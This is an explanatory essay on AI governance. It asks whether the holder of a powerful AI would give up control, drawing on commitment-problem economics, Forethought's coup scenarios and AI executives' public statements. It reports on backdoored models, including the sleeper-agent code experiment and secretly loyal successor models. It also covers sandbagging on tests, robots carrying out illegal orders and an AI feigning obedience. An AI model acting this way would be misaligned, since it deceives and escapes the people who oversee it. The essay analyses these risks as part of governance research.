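# Would an AI developer give up control of a powerful AI, and what could make its promise credible?

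## What giving up control of an AI would mean

Several companies in the United States are openly trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work, including research, strategy and hacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such systems *powerful AI*. Other common names are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which usually refers to an especially high level of performance. A company that built one well before its rivals might gain a great deal of power over everyone else, and so might the few people inside the company who direct it. Researchers in AI governance therefore ask whether those people would later share that power or hand it over, and whether others have any reason to believe a promise to do so.

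In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model that is far ahead of every other. The company has shareholders, a board, several thousand employees and a government that regulates it, but in practice five people can decide what the model does: the chief executive, the heads of research and security, and two engineers who run the data centres. For years the company has said that this kind of technology should belong to everyone. The five could pass the model to their government, put it under a board with outside members, forbid it certain tasks, or delete it. They could also go on as before, which requires no decision. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes the same situation, in which the leading project might give power back to others after a fast enough burst of progress, "but that would be the project's choice".

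### What control consists of

Control of an AI model has several parts, which different people can hold. The most basic is possession of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run and alter the model. Control of *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, matters as much because it determines how many copies of the model can work at once. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, provided that each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Someone who stole the weights but had only a few hundred chips could run the same model, but would get a tiny fraction of the work the company could get from it.

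Control also includes the right to retrain the model, and so to change what it is disposed to do. Once AI systems design their own successors, this power extends to later models. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive directs an AI workforce to give the next generation of models a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person against the stated rules. Each generation then builds the same disposition into the next, without any other human needing to know.

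Control of an AI also includes control of the instructions it obeys. Developers set out how a model should behave in a *model specification*, which some of them call a constitution. Who controls the model depends partly on what this document leaves open and who may amend it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI to follow any legal instruction, and the AI then obeys unethical but legal orders, including one to insert secret loyalties into its successor. The note on world government adds that the most obvious arrangement would give a project's governing board the final say on unclear passages in the constitution and on changes to it. A board with that authority controls the model even if the constitution never mentions the board.

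Finally, a developer can keep versions of a model that few outsiders get to use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a news report of June 2026, the AI company Anthropic built its public model Claude Fable 5 on the same base as Claude Mythos 5 and added safeguards for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flags a request, an older model answers it. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. These precautions against misuse are sensible, but they let the developer decide who gets the strongest version, and its own leaders may face fewer restrictions than anyone else. Forethought recommends securing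 versions without safeguards against senior executives too.

Owning the company does not automatically give someone this control. Shareholders own the company, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. But Forethought warns that once powerful AI exists, a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore their demands. A government may also have control, because it starts out with far more force than any firm. It can monitor the firm, and can take it over or threaten to. Whether the five people control their model therefore depends on whether the board or soldiers could in fact lock them out of the data centre. The *holder* of a powerful AI is the person or group that can in practice decide what it does, whatever their formal role.

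A developer can share an AI's profits without sharing control of it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, its gift would be worth $100 billion. A 5% stake carries at most a small vote, and by itself gives no say over weights, compute or training.

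### How large a lead AI could confer

The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for whoever has it to impose their will on all others and to keep doing so. A country that could dominate its rivals for only two years, until they caught up, would not have a decisive advantage in this sense.

Forethought considers such an advantage plausible if AI accelerates AI progress enough. In this scenario, which Forethought calls speculative, the leading project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a comparable system. How likely this is depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders. If the project still needs foreign parts for its chips, suppliers can refuse to sell or demand a copy of the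 weights in exchange.

Patell and Guest are more doubtful. They argue that an aggressor would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which would require meeting a series of demanding technical conditions. They also cite a forthcoming study by Coates, which concludes that even sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to yield a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody can settle this by experiment, but it is a serious reason to doubt that AI would make world domination possible. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a few people could seize a single country, because nuclear weapons deter other states but offer little protection against a seizure of power from within. Forethought points out that a fraction of the armed forces might be enough for such a seizure, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep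 the rest from intervening. The question about the five people is therefore serious even if no AI ever confers a decisive advantage over the whole world.

### Forms and moments of relinquishment

*Relinquishment* means giving up control of a powerful AI by transferring it, sharing it, limiting its use or destroying the means to it.

In a transfer, someone else becomes the holder, as when the five hand the weights, the data centres and the right to retrain to an elected government. Weights are a file, so the company could deliver a copy and still have its own. As long as it keeps that copy and its chips, there are two holders. Forethought's examples of giving power back are publishing the model and passing its weights to political leaders, and a company could do either while keeping everything it had before.

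Sharing control leaves the old holder with part of it, either as a vote on what the model does or as a copy of the model. Parties hold votes in a *joint project*, an AI development body that several states or many shareholders own and govern. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a similar project, which major governments would set up and many existing efforts would join. Forethought recommends sharing copies, with developers giving several independent parties access to their most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive access. A party with a vote needs the consent of others before the model does anything, but a party with a copy can act alone, so the others depend on their own copies for safety.

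Limits on use leave the AI with its holder but restrict what the holder can do with it. One example is a model specification that forbids the AI to help with a coup. Another is the international authority that OpenAI proposed in the same 2023 statement. Modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would inspect AI projects above a certain size, require audits and restrict deployment. Patell and Guest's *restraint* is also a limit on use, because the United States would keep an overwhelmingly strong AI but promise not to threaten the survival of other countries with it. The value of a limit depends on how hard it is to remove. If the five wrote the specification and can rewrite it tomorrow, it does little more than record their intentions.

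A company can give up control of an AI by destroying the weights, and perhaps also the chips and the records of how it trained the model. Deleting the weights alone mostly delays the company's return to control, since people who have trained a model once and still have their data centres can train it again.

Timing affects both how much a developer gives up and who can press it to do so. Before the capability exists, a developer gives up little by signing a promise, and it still needs investors, employees, customers and the goodwill of governments, all of whom can ask for one. But nobody yet knows exactly what the promise would cover. While the lead is growing, the developer has something real to hand over, and outsiders can still press for it by withholding chips or threatening to take over the company. Their leverage shrinks as the lead grows. Employees may lose leverage too. Executives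 now depend on staff who can refuse orders, and Forethought expects that AI systems loyal to one person could replace such staff. Once the lead is decisive, nobody can compel the holder to give up control, so whether it does depends on what it then wants.

Outsiders therefore want assurance early, even though the promised act may not be due until later. Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and a *credible commitment* as one that the other side believes the pledger will uphold. Game theorists use a stricter test, which requires that keeping the pledge be rational for the pledger when it falls due. Even a sincere promise can fail this test. In what is called the commitment problem, a deal that would benefit everyone may fall through because one party will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them.

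Credibility is a matter of degree, though. Patell and Guest observe that rivals of the United States may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the country is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. The stronger these doubts, the less reassurance the rivals need. If they expect to catch up eventually, a promise has to last only until they do. This argument is about states. A company's promise has one advantage over a state's, because a government can enforce what the company signed as long as it still has power over the company.

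### Human control, and control by which humans

Public statements about AI often mix two questions: whether humans stay in control of AI, and which humans do. In a June 2026 statement, OpenAI said it did not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and a few lines later that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". The title of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, is equally consistent with everyone having a say and with only five people having one.

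At other times, Altman has treated the questions separately. In a September post, he named two ways that AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he drew the same distinction on a podcast and added that several competing AI efforts would be much better for the world.

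A model that obeys its five operators perfectly is under human control, but its obedience makes those five people more powerful, because an AI that reliably follows orders is more useful to anyone who wants to seize power. The danger remains even if the model isn't truly obedient. Forethought argues that people might stage a coup with an AI that only pretended to serve them, and rule until it turned on them. However, if the five cannot really direct the model, they have no control to hand over, and transferring the model would only pass the problem to someone else.

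### The state of the race, and four positions

No company is publicly known to have a lead like the imagined firm's, so a sole holder is a scenario to prepare for, not a description of the present. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development and are close together. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into a single index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on it in November with 65 points, PYMNTS reported, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts the newer Neon third, with 61. Other tests give a different order. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. An OpenAI model had led the index in January, with Anthropic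 and Google just behind, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were further back. In late October Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best of them, 12 points below the leader. Moonshot had not yet released its weights, but no model with weights already available scored higher. Such rankings would miss a lead that a company kept secret.

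Forethought thinks that competition between companies reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because executives or officials could still exploit their position inside any one of several similar projects. People who take this scenario seriously disagree about what would happen next and what to do beforehand. Some expect whoever gains control to keep it, despite any earlier promises. Others think that whoever gains control may well share it or give it up voluntarily. A third group makes no prediction about those intentions and wants to constrain the developer before it becomes powerful, while outsiders can still enforce the constraints. Still others argue that no single developer, however well-meaning or tightly constrained, should ever hold such control.

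## The case that a developer would keep control

The argument that a developer would keep control starts from a general difficulty with deals between people who hold power and people who don't. It doesn't depend on the five people in the imagined company being greedy or dishonest.

### Why a deal that would benefit everyone can fail

Many rulers keep their countries poor when they could let them prosper and take a share of the gains. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asks why. The economist Ronald Coase reasoned that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most in total, no matter who owns what at the start. Applied to politics, his reasoning implies that a society will get good policies whoever rules it, because the people who lose from a bad policy can pay the ruler to drop it.

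Acemoglu thinks the evidence contradicts this. North and South Korea had about the same income per head in 1950, and South Korea's later grew to ten times North Korea's. By the 1990s at the latest, the North's leaders could see that their policies were failing, but they kept those policies because they gained more under the system than they would have under the alternative.

Acemoglu's explanation is that such bargains take time to carry out, so someone has to enforce them. Normally the state does this, but when one party is the ruler, nobody has the power to hold the ruler to the bargain. The commitment problem therefore affects both the ruler's promises and the citizens'. A ruler who stays in power cannot make a binding promise not to abuse it later. If the ruler instead steps down in return for payment, the citizens can refuse to pay, because the ruler no longer has the means to force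 them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could stop the five from giving up control. If they keep it, they get 100 units of whatever they value and everyone else gets 20. If they hand it over, the total rises to 200, and the public promises them 110 of that, which leaves 90 for everyone else. Both sides would gain. But the five have to hand over first, and afterwards the public can either pay the 110 or break its promise and leave them with 10. If *p* is the probability that the public will pay, handing over is worth

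110*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 100*p*

to the five, on average. This is more than 100 only if *p* is above 0.9. The five would have to be more than 90% sure of a payment when the public could save 100 by not making it.

Suppose the five offer instead to keep control and share the proceeds. The total again reaches 200, but only if the public cooperates by working, investing and supplying chips, and the five promise to leave it 90. Once the public has done its part, they can take 190 and leave it 10. They gain 80 by breaking their word, and nobody can stop them. A public that expects this gets 10 by cooperating and 20 by holding back, so it holds back. (It has less to lose than the five, though. With these numbers it would come out ahead on average if it saw more than a one-in-eight chance that they would keep their promise.)

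Paying the five in advance does not solve the problem, because a public that controls the AI can take the money back. If the five keep a working copy of the AI to protect themselves, they have not given up control.

Acemoglu does not conclude that such promises always fail. Rulers and citizens deal with each other year after year, and a ruler may keep a promise today for the sake of income tomorrow. Suppose citizens produce output worth 1 every year, and the most a ruler can tax without driving them into work that escapes taxation is *s*. The ruler can collect *s* every year, or seize the whole output once and find nothing worth seizing afterwards. If next year's income is worth a fraction β of this year's to the ruler, the steady tax is worth

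*s* + β*s* + β²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − β)

and keeping the promise pays if this comes to at least 1. With *s* at 0.4, β must be at least 0.6. If the ruler also has a 20% chance of losing power each year, β must be at least 0.75, so insecure rulers make less reliable promises. Promises become more reliable if citizens have a good chance of removing a ruler who breaks them, and Acemoglu sees this as the use of constitutional checks.

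Courts can enforce a contract against an AI company today, so the argument applies only to a developer that has become too powerful for them to do so, or to one that is bargaining with the state itself. Even then, the five might trust their government. Stable democracies repay their lenders, partly because they expect to borrow again, and someone who trusted a government as much as its lenders do might well put the chance of payment above 90%. But a government borrows every year and would buy out the holder of a powerful AI only once, so its reputation as a borrower is weaker evidence that it would pay in such a deal.

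### A laboratory test

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested a simplified version of Acemoglu's argument on 160 students at a university in Argentina. A computer made half of them rulers and half citizens, although the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The citizen chose how hard to work, and the pair's total payoff rose from 1 point (about five dollars) with no effort to 2.5 points with full effort. The ruler could tax the citizen's income, or give up the power to tax in return for a payment the citizen had promised.

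The experimenters varied whose promises the rules enforced. In one group, nobody had to keep a promise. In two others, the ruler's promise about the tax had a 25% or 75% chance of being binding, depending on the group. In the last group, the citizen always had to make the promised payment. Each student played four paid rounds under the same rule, never with the same partner twice in a row, which gave 80 decisions per group. The predictions assume that everyone is selfish and willing to lie.

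| Promises the rules enforced | Rulers predicted to give up power | Rulers who did | Predicted total payoff | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Ruler's, 25% of the time | 0% | 4% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Ruler's, 75% of the time | 0% | 2.5% | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Citizen's, always | 100% | 51% | 2.50 | 2.01 |

The main prediction held. Few rulers gave up power when they had to rely on the citizen's goodwill, but about half did when they were certain of payment. A weak guarantee, with a 25% chance that the ruler's promise would bind, left the total about the same as no guarantee.

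Two results also contradicted the theory. When promises were not enforceable, rulers still gave up power in 8 of 80 decisions, and citizens then paid them 0.59 points on average, although they could have paid nothing. Rulers in that group who kept power earned 0.98 points, so trusting the citizens seems to have left rulers worse off, although with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant.

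Rulers also kept power in 39 of 80 decisions even when payment was certain. A selfish ruler facing a selfish citizen should have accepted anything above 0.5, but the refused offers averaged 0.74 and the accepted ones 1.19. Rulers who refused then earned 1.02 by taxing, because citizens worked harder than the theory assumed. Many refusals therefore look like reasonable judgements that the offer was too low. Galiani and colleagues suggest that some rulers may also have been punishing a stingy offer. So even a perfect guarantee would not be enough for the five if the public offered them less than they could expect to get by staying in charge.

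The players were students playing for a few dollars, and a ruler who stepped down could at worst receive nothing. That probably makes giving up power look easier than it would be for someone with a great deal to lose. But 10% handed over power with no guarantee, so refusal isn't certain.

Some people also seem to value being in charge for its own sake. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found that people often kept authority in an experiment even when delegating it would have served their material interest. In an earlier version of the study, Fehr and colleagues reported that this tendency was much stronger in people who were more averse to losses. A small preference of this kind matters in the worked example. If the five value control itself at 5, they need to be 95% sure of payment. If they value it at 10, even a certain payment of 110 only leaves them indifferent.

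### What changes when AI can do the work

In Acemoglu's model and in the Argentine laboratory, rulers have a reason to treat citizens well, because citizens who stop working leave little to tax. Real rulers depend on people in other ways too. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Tom Davidson's interviewer recalled the saying that "no person rules alone". Even a dictator cannot collect all the taxes or hold all the guns himself. Davidson wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and its central claim is that AI could end this dependence by replacing soldiers, officials and workers.

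The economic part of this claim fits Acemoglu's model, which includes income from natural resources that the ruler receives whatever the citizens do. AI that did most of the work would turn much of a country's output into income of that kind. Forethought similarly compares this situation to countries rich in oil or minerals, whose governments often become less accountable because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. If citizens can no longer reduce a ruler's income by withdrawing their work, the ruler can seize everything this year without losing income next year. Repeated dealings can then no longer give the ruler a reason to keep a promise.

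The political part of the argument is that AI could replace people whose refusal to cooperate can defeat a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that all the other soldiers will go along. In the United States this works against a coup, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson also mentions coup-makers in Ghana who handed back power because the rest of society would not cooperate. With enough capable AI, they could have replaced the people who refused.

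Armies may automate even if nobody is planning a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI, and that choosing not to may look irresponsible. It also says that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether AI weapons would allow the same kind of disobedience.

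Forethought identifies three risk factors for AI-enabled coups: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

Open loyalty could come about through ordinary requests, because leaders have legitimate authority and it does not look sinister when they ask for systems that follow their orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers because of tension with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't decide which takes priority when the two conflict, and the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that current law might permit robots programmed simply to obey the commander in chief.

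Secret loyalty is harder to achieve, but researchers have built crude versions. Davidson described an experiment at Anthropic in which a model wrote secure code when its input showed that the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it showed 2024. At the time of the interview, Davidson thought testers could probably catch any such model by trying enough inputs. A more capable model might hide its loyalty better, and outside auditors might have to examine it with weaker AI than the company has. Davidson guesses that only 10% of military systems would need to be disloyal if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

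One company could gain exclusive access to the strongest models if rising costs drive competitors out or automated research lets it pull ahead. Within a company, the chief executive could gain exclusive access by demanding an exemption from security rules that keep most employees away from those models. According to Davidson, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of the company's compute might have the equivalent of a million able people working on how to seize power. The leader could also tell the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

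These factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with an AI that nobody else has could use it to plant secret loyalties that others can't detect.

All of this assumes powerful AI, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely on it. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years at about 10%. This is a rough judgement, since no such coup has happened before. It also doesn't estimate how likely a holder is to keep control, because the five already have their AI and can keep it without seizing a country, simply by doing nothing. The coup scenarios are relevant to what they could do if someone tried to take it away.

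### Motives other than greed

Someone who controls a powerful AI might keep control for fear that someone worse would take it. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US government AI project and worries that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. To prevent this, Reeves has the AI workforce make all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and takes over as head of state. Reeves could defend each step as a way to prevent harm.

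A more familiar version of this fear is about other companies. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or country would build the same dangerous technology. The page concludes that governments should halt everyone at once, but a chief executive could conclude from the same premise that their own company must stay ahead. This motive is strongest while the race is close. It weakens once one developer has a decisive lead, because that developer can then stop its rivals. It also gives no reason to refuse outsiders a vote on what the model does.

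A holder who broke the law or made enemies on the way to power may fear prosecution or revenge, and will want immunity before stepping down. By Acemoglu's reasoning, the former holder could not enforce that promise either. In the worked example, suppose that a broken promise means prison, which the five value at −100 instead of 10. Handing over is then worth 110*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and they need to be just over 95% sure that the public will keep its word. The increase is modest because the threshold was already high, at 90%. A company that has stayed within the law and hands over early has little to fear, but one that has resisted its government for years may have a great deal to fear.

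The last motive is the belief that one's own judgement is the safest available. The five may sincerely want what is best for everyone, and doubt that a parliament or an international body would handle the technology as carefully as they do. They would then expect the total to fall after a handover, not rise to 200 as the worked example assumes. No payment, even a guaranteed one, can answer that objection. Almost any holder could form this belief, since people who distrusted their own judgement would be less likely to lead such a project. But unlike purely selfish holders, people with this motive have a reason to give up control if they see evidence that others would govern the AI well, or that they themselves might be wrong.

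### Whether other people could stop the holder

An obvious objection is that a company is made up of many people. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people take part in developing a leading model, so anyone who tried to use it for private ends would risk discovery. Investors, chip suppliers and governments can also put pressure on a company. testdrivenzen, a pseudonymous forum writer, complains that AI researchers treat governments as bystanders in a contest between companies. The writer argues that the winning company would have to gain control of every government on Earth to stop everyone else from building AI irresponsibly, and asks why governments would let it. The post is short and offers no evidence, but the question is fair.

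The reply is that people can resist only while the holder still needs them or cannot overpower them, and some groups may lose that ability much sooner than others. Staff could be the first to lose their leverage. Davidson expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because automating it would be very profitable and the people building AI know the work well. Investors have leverage until the company can pay for its own data centres.

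A government would be much harder to escape. Forethought sketches a scenario in which a company's AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and the company builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which disable key officials and officers. This is the least convincing part of the case, because it needs a vast physical build-up that the state either fails to understand or fails to stop in time. A government that saw the danger could take over the company while it still had the stronger force. The prediction that the developer would keep control would then be wrong, but the officials who took over would control the AI and face the same commitment problem.

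A company's own choices also affect how quickly it stops needing its staff. In Davidson's worst case, all the AI researchers report to one person. A company could instead automate one team at a time and keep humans in charge of each. It could also train its AI to refuse some orders, as a person might. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The passage likens Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. However, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, as any developer can rewrite its model specification.

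The holder's allies may have the best reason to resist. Forethought points out that a leader who had seized power could later replace even close supporters with AI. A chief executive who wants help from the heads of research and security therefore has to promise them a share of the power, and they have no more reason to trust that promise than the public has. They would do better to refuse while the chief executive still needs them. But each has to see the danger in time and believe that the others will refuse too. Singh's account of coups suggests that a plotter can succeed by persuading everyone that nobody else will object.

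## The case that a developer would share or give up control

The commitment problem can stop a bargain, because nobody could enforce a payment to the five. But if they want other people to have control, they can hand it over without asking for anything in return. The case that they would give up control therefore depends on what they would want. People who make this case point to what AI executives already say about concentrated power, to the generosity that vast wealth might allow, and to the effect that being safe might have on a ruler's character.

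### What AI executives have said

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way would be much better than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He writes that OpenAI will "resist" the technology's potential to concentrate power. He also writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs", which would still give the labs a part in those decisions.

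Altman's specific commitments are narrower. He says OpenAI aims to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers before going further. He also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. His example of a possible change is that OpenAI might give users less freedom in order to protect better against AI's risks. He does not promise to hand over weights, compute or the right to retrain, and he does not say what would trigger a transfer or who would receive it.

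OpenAI mainly offers people access to its AI rather than control over it. A billion people could use the five's model every day while the five decided what it refused to do and what replaced it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman doesn't present a range of competing providers as the alternative to concentration, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising power. In June OpenAI set a stricter standard, that a small number of institutions should not control most of the capability. In the same statement, it promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI. If all those AGIs ran in OpenAI's data centres, under its rules, OpenAI would not meet that standard.

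Altman was more pointed in his posts of 14 September, giving a laboratory that ends up with too much power as an example of what could go wrong, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas* (2026). Scribner quotes his fear that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". His proposed remedies mostly concerned safety. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* lists a slower pace, interest in independent auditors, and written safety arguments before major training runs. An auditor can check whether a company is building its AI safely without having any say over who directs it.

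Nine days later Altman told the United Nations Security Council that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", as Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reports. He was rejecting confidence in one's own judgement as a reason to keep control, though he may one day have such control himself. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should help shape them. That would be a weak form of sharing if the company still made the decisions. At the same meeting the United States opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

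Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that Altman told his staff in October about three ways to govern superintelligence: an international inspectorate, a merger of the leading laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. He preferred the inspectorate and rejected the dominant company, but he also said that OpenAI could not afford to give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree. A company can sincerely hold both views, but one that does will keep its position until others act, and they may never do so.

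Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, says the AI race is a result of the companies' own decisions and disputes the idea that they have no choice (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

The firmest wording came in November, when OpenAI said it would sooner go without superintelligence than let humanity lose control of its future, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). The five could keep that promise as worded and still remain in charge. *Introducing AI Futures*, a blog post from OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, does address which humans have control, and calls for a balance of power in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest. But Dean Ball republished the post in *These Parchment Barriers* and tells readers there that it reflects only his own views, not OpenAI's.

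In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, ranks AI companies as the next source of danger after authoritarian governments. He pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He writes that AI companies control the data centres and the best models, and could use their products to brainwash huge numbers of users (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He therefore wants a lot of scrutiny of how AI companies are governed. Inviting scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to obey the people who scrutinise it.

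Amodei also writes that people at the forefront of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power", as quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*. He and Anthropic's six other co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Adolescence of Technology*. On power, he says only what such people should be willing to do, and gives no date or recipient. A founder could give away 80% of a fortune and still direct the model. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critical commentary, says Amodei's essay confirms that Anthropic will stay in the race because others would go ahead regardless.

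Amodei came closest to saying who would receive control in a September interview with CBS. According to Infobae, he said it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some kind of joint governance by democratic governments. Joint governance could give those governments a vote on what the model does, a copy of it, or only a right to inspect it. They would also have to set up the arrangement first.

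### Whether wealth would make a holder generous

Seth Herd, who writes about how to make AI act as people intend, argued in 2026 that a ruler with superintelligent AI could make everyone richer than anyone has ever been by giving away a tiny share of the AI's output. Most people give little to strangers, he observes, but few give nothing. Suppose that making everyone else rich takes ten times the world's present output each year. That would be half of what an AI produces if it produces twenty times present output, but only 1% if it produces a thousand times. Herd also thinks that most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

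Vladimir Slepnev, who debated Herd in writing, doubts that holders of powerful AI would ever have a surplus to spare. If several compete, each has to spend resources on the contest, and the winners will probably be those who spend least on ordinary people. This objection is weaker if one holder has a decisive lead. Slepnev also points to homelessness that rich societies could easily prevent but don't. This suggests that wealth doesn't automatically make people generous, although no single person today could end homelessness with one instruction, as the holder of a powerful AI might. He adds that a ruler with resources to spare could spend them on favourites, or on newly created beings the ruler prefers to existing people.

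Even if Herd is right, his arithmetic is a reason to expect gifts, not shared control. Whoever controls a powerful AI could give away most of its enormous output without noticing the loss, but could not give others a veto and still be able to overrule them, however rich everyone became. Whoever keeps control can also stop the gifts. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed version of a POLITICO interview, reports that Altman finds it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the proceeds. According to the summary, he attributes this approach to Anthropic, though he runs a competing company.

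Abundance removes one obstacle to giving up control. If the five would live in luxury either way, they lose nothing material by handing it over. A mild preference might then decide the matter, whether it is a wish to do right or a liking for being in charge, and Fehr and colleagues' experiments suggest that a liking for being in charge is common.

The wish for admiration is likewise ambiguous, because a holder of power could earn admiration by handing it over or by keeping it and giving gifts. One commenter on the debate feared that a dictator would manage culture and opinion to stay well regarded. Herd conceded that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of them. He thought this would not necessarily do much harm, and doubted that it would satisfy someone who wanted real approval.

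### Whether secure power would improve its holder

Herd's more original claim is that rulers have been cruel largely because they were in danger. Most monarchs risked death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost power, so they fought rivals without mercy. Scarcity and bad information did much of the remaining damage. A Soviet regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Russian nobles squeezed their serfs hardest when they faced financial ruin. (Herd says that everything he knows about serfdom in this period came from asking AI models, so the example illustrates his reasoning better than it supports it.)

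A person with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would be in a new position, because nobody could threaten them, they would not need anyone else's labour or land, and they could get an accurate answer to any question. Herd expects such a person to hear criticism, ask the AI whether the critics have a point, and revise their values over decades or centuries. Since most people wish others more good than harm, he thinks this person would usually end up with values most of us would like.

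If one powerful person gains control of such an AI and holds it for as long as they want, he puts the chance of good to very good long-term outcomes at 90–99% and the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%. He calls these guesses unreliable and says he has found almost no other close analysis of the question. He would prefer that nobody build such a system until people understand it better, and he defends sole control only as less dangerous than giving many people AI that could seize power.

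These figures describe what a ruler would do with power while keeping it, not whether the ruler would give it up. In Herd's best cases, the ruler does roughly what everyone would prefer and reserves substantial resources for pet projects, but Herd doesn't predict that the ruler would step down. He even thinks someone with secure power is unlikely to commit to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up freedom.

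His mechanism also gives the holder a reason to keep control. The five would be safe because they controlled the AI. If they handed it over, they would have to rely on the new holder's promise to protect them, which by Acemoglu's reasoning they couldn't enforce.

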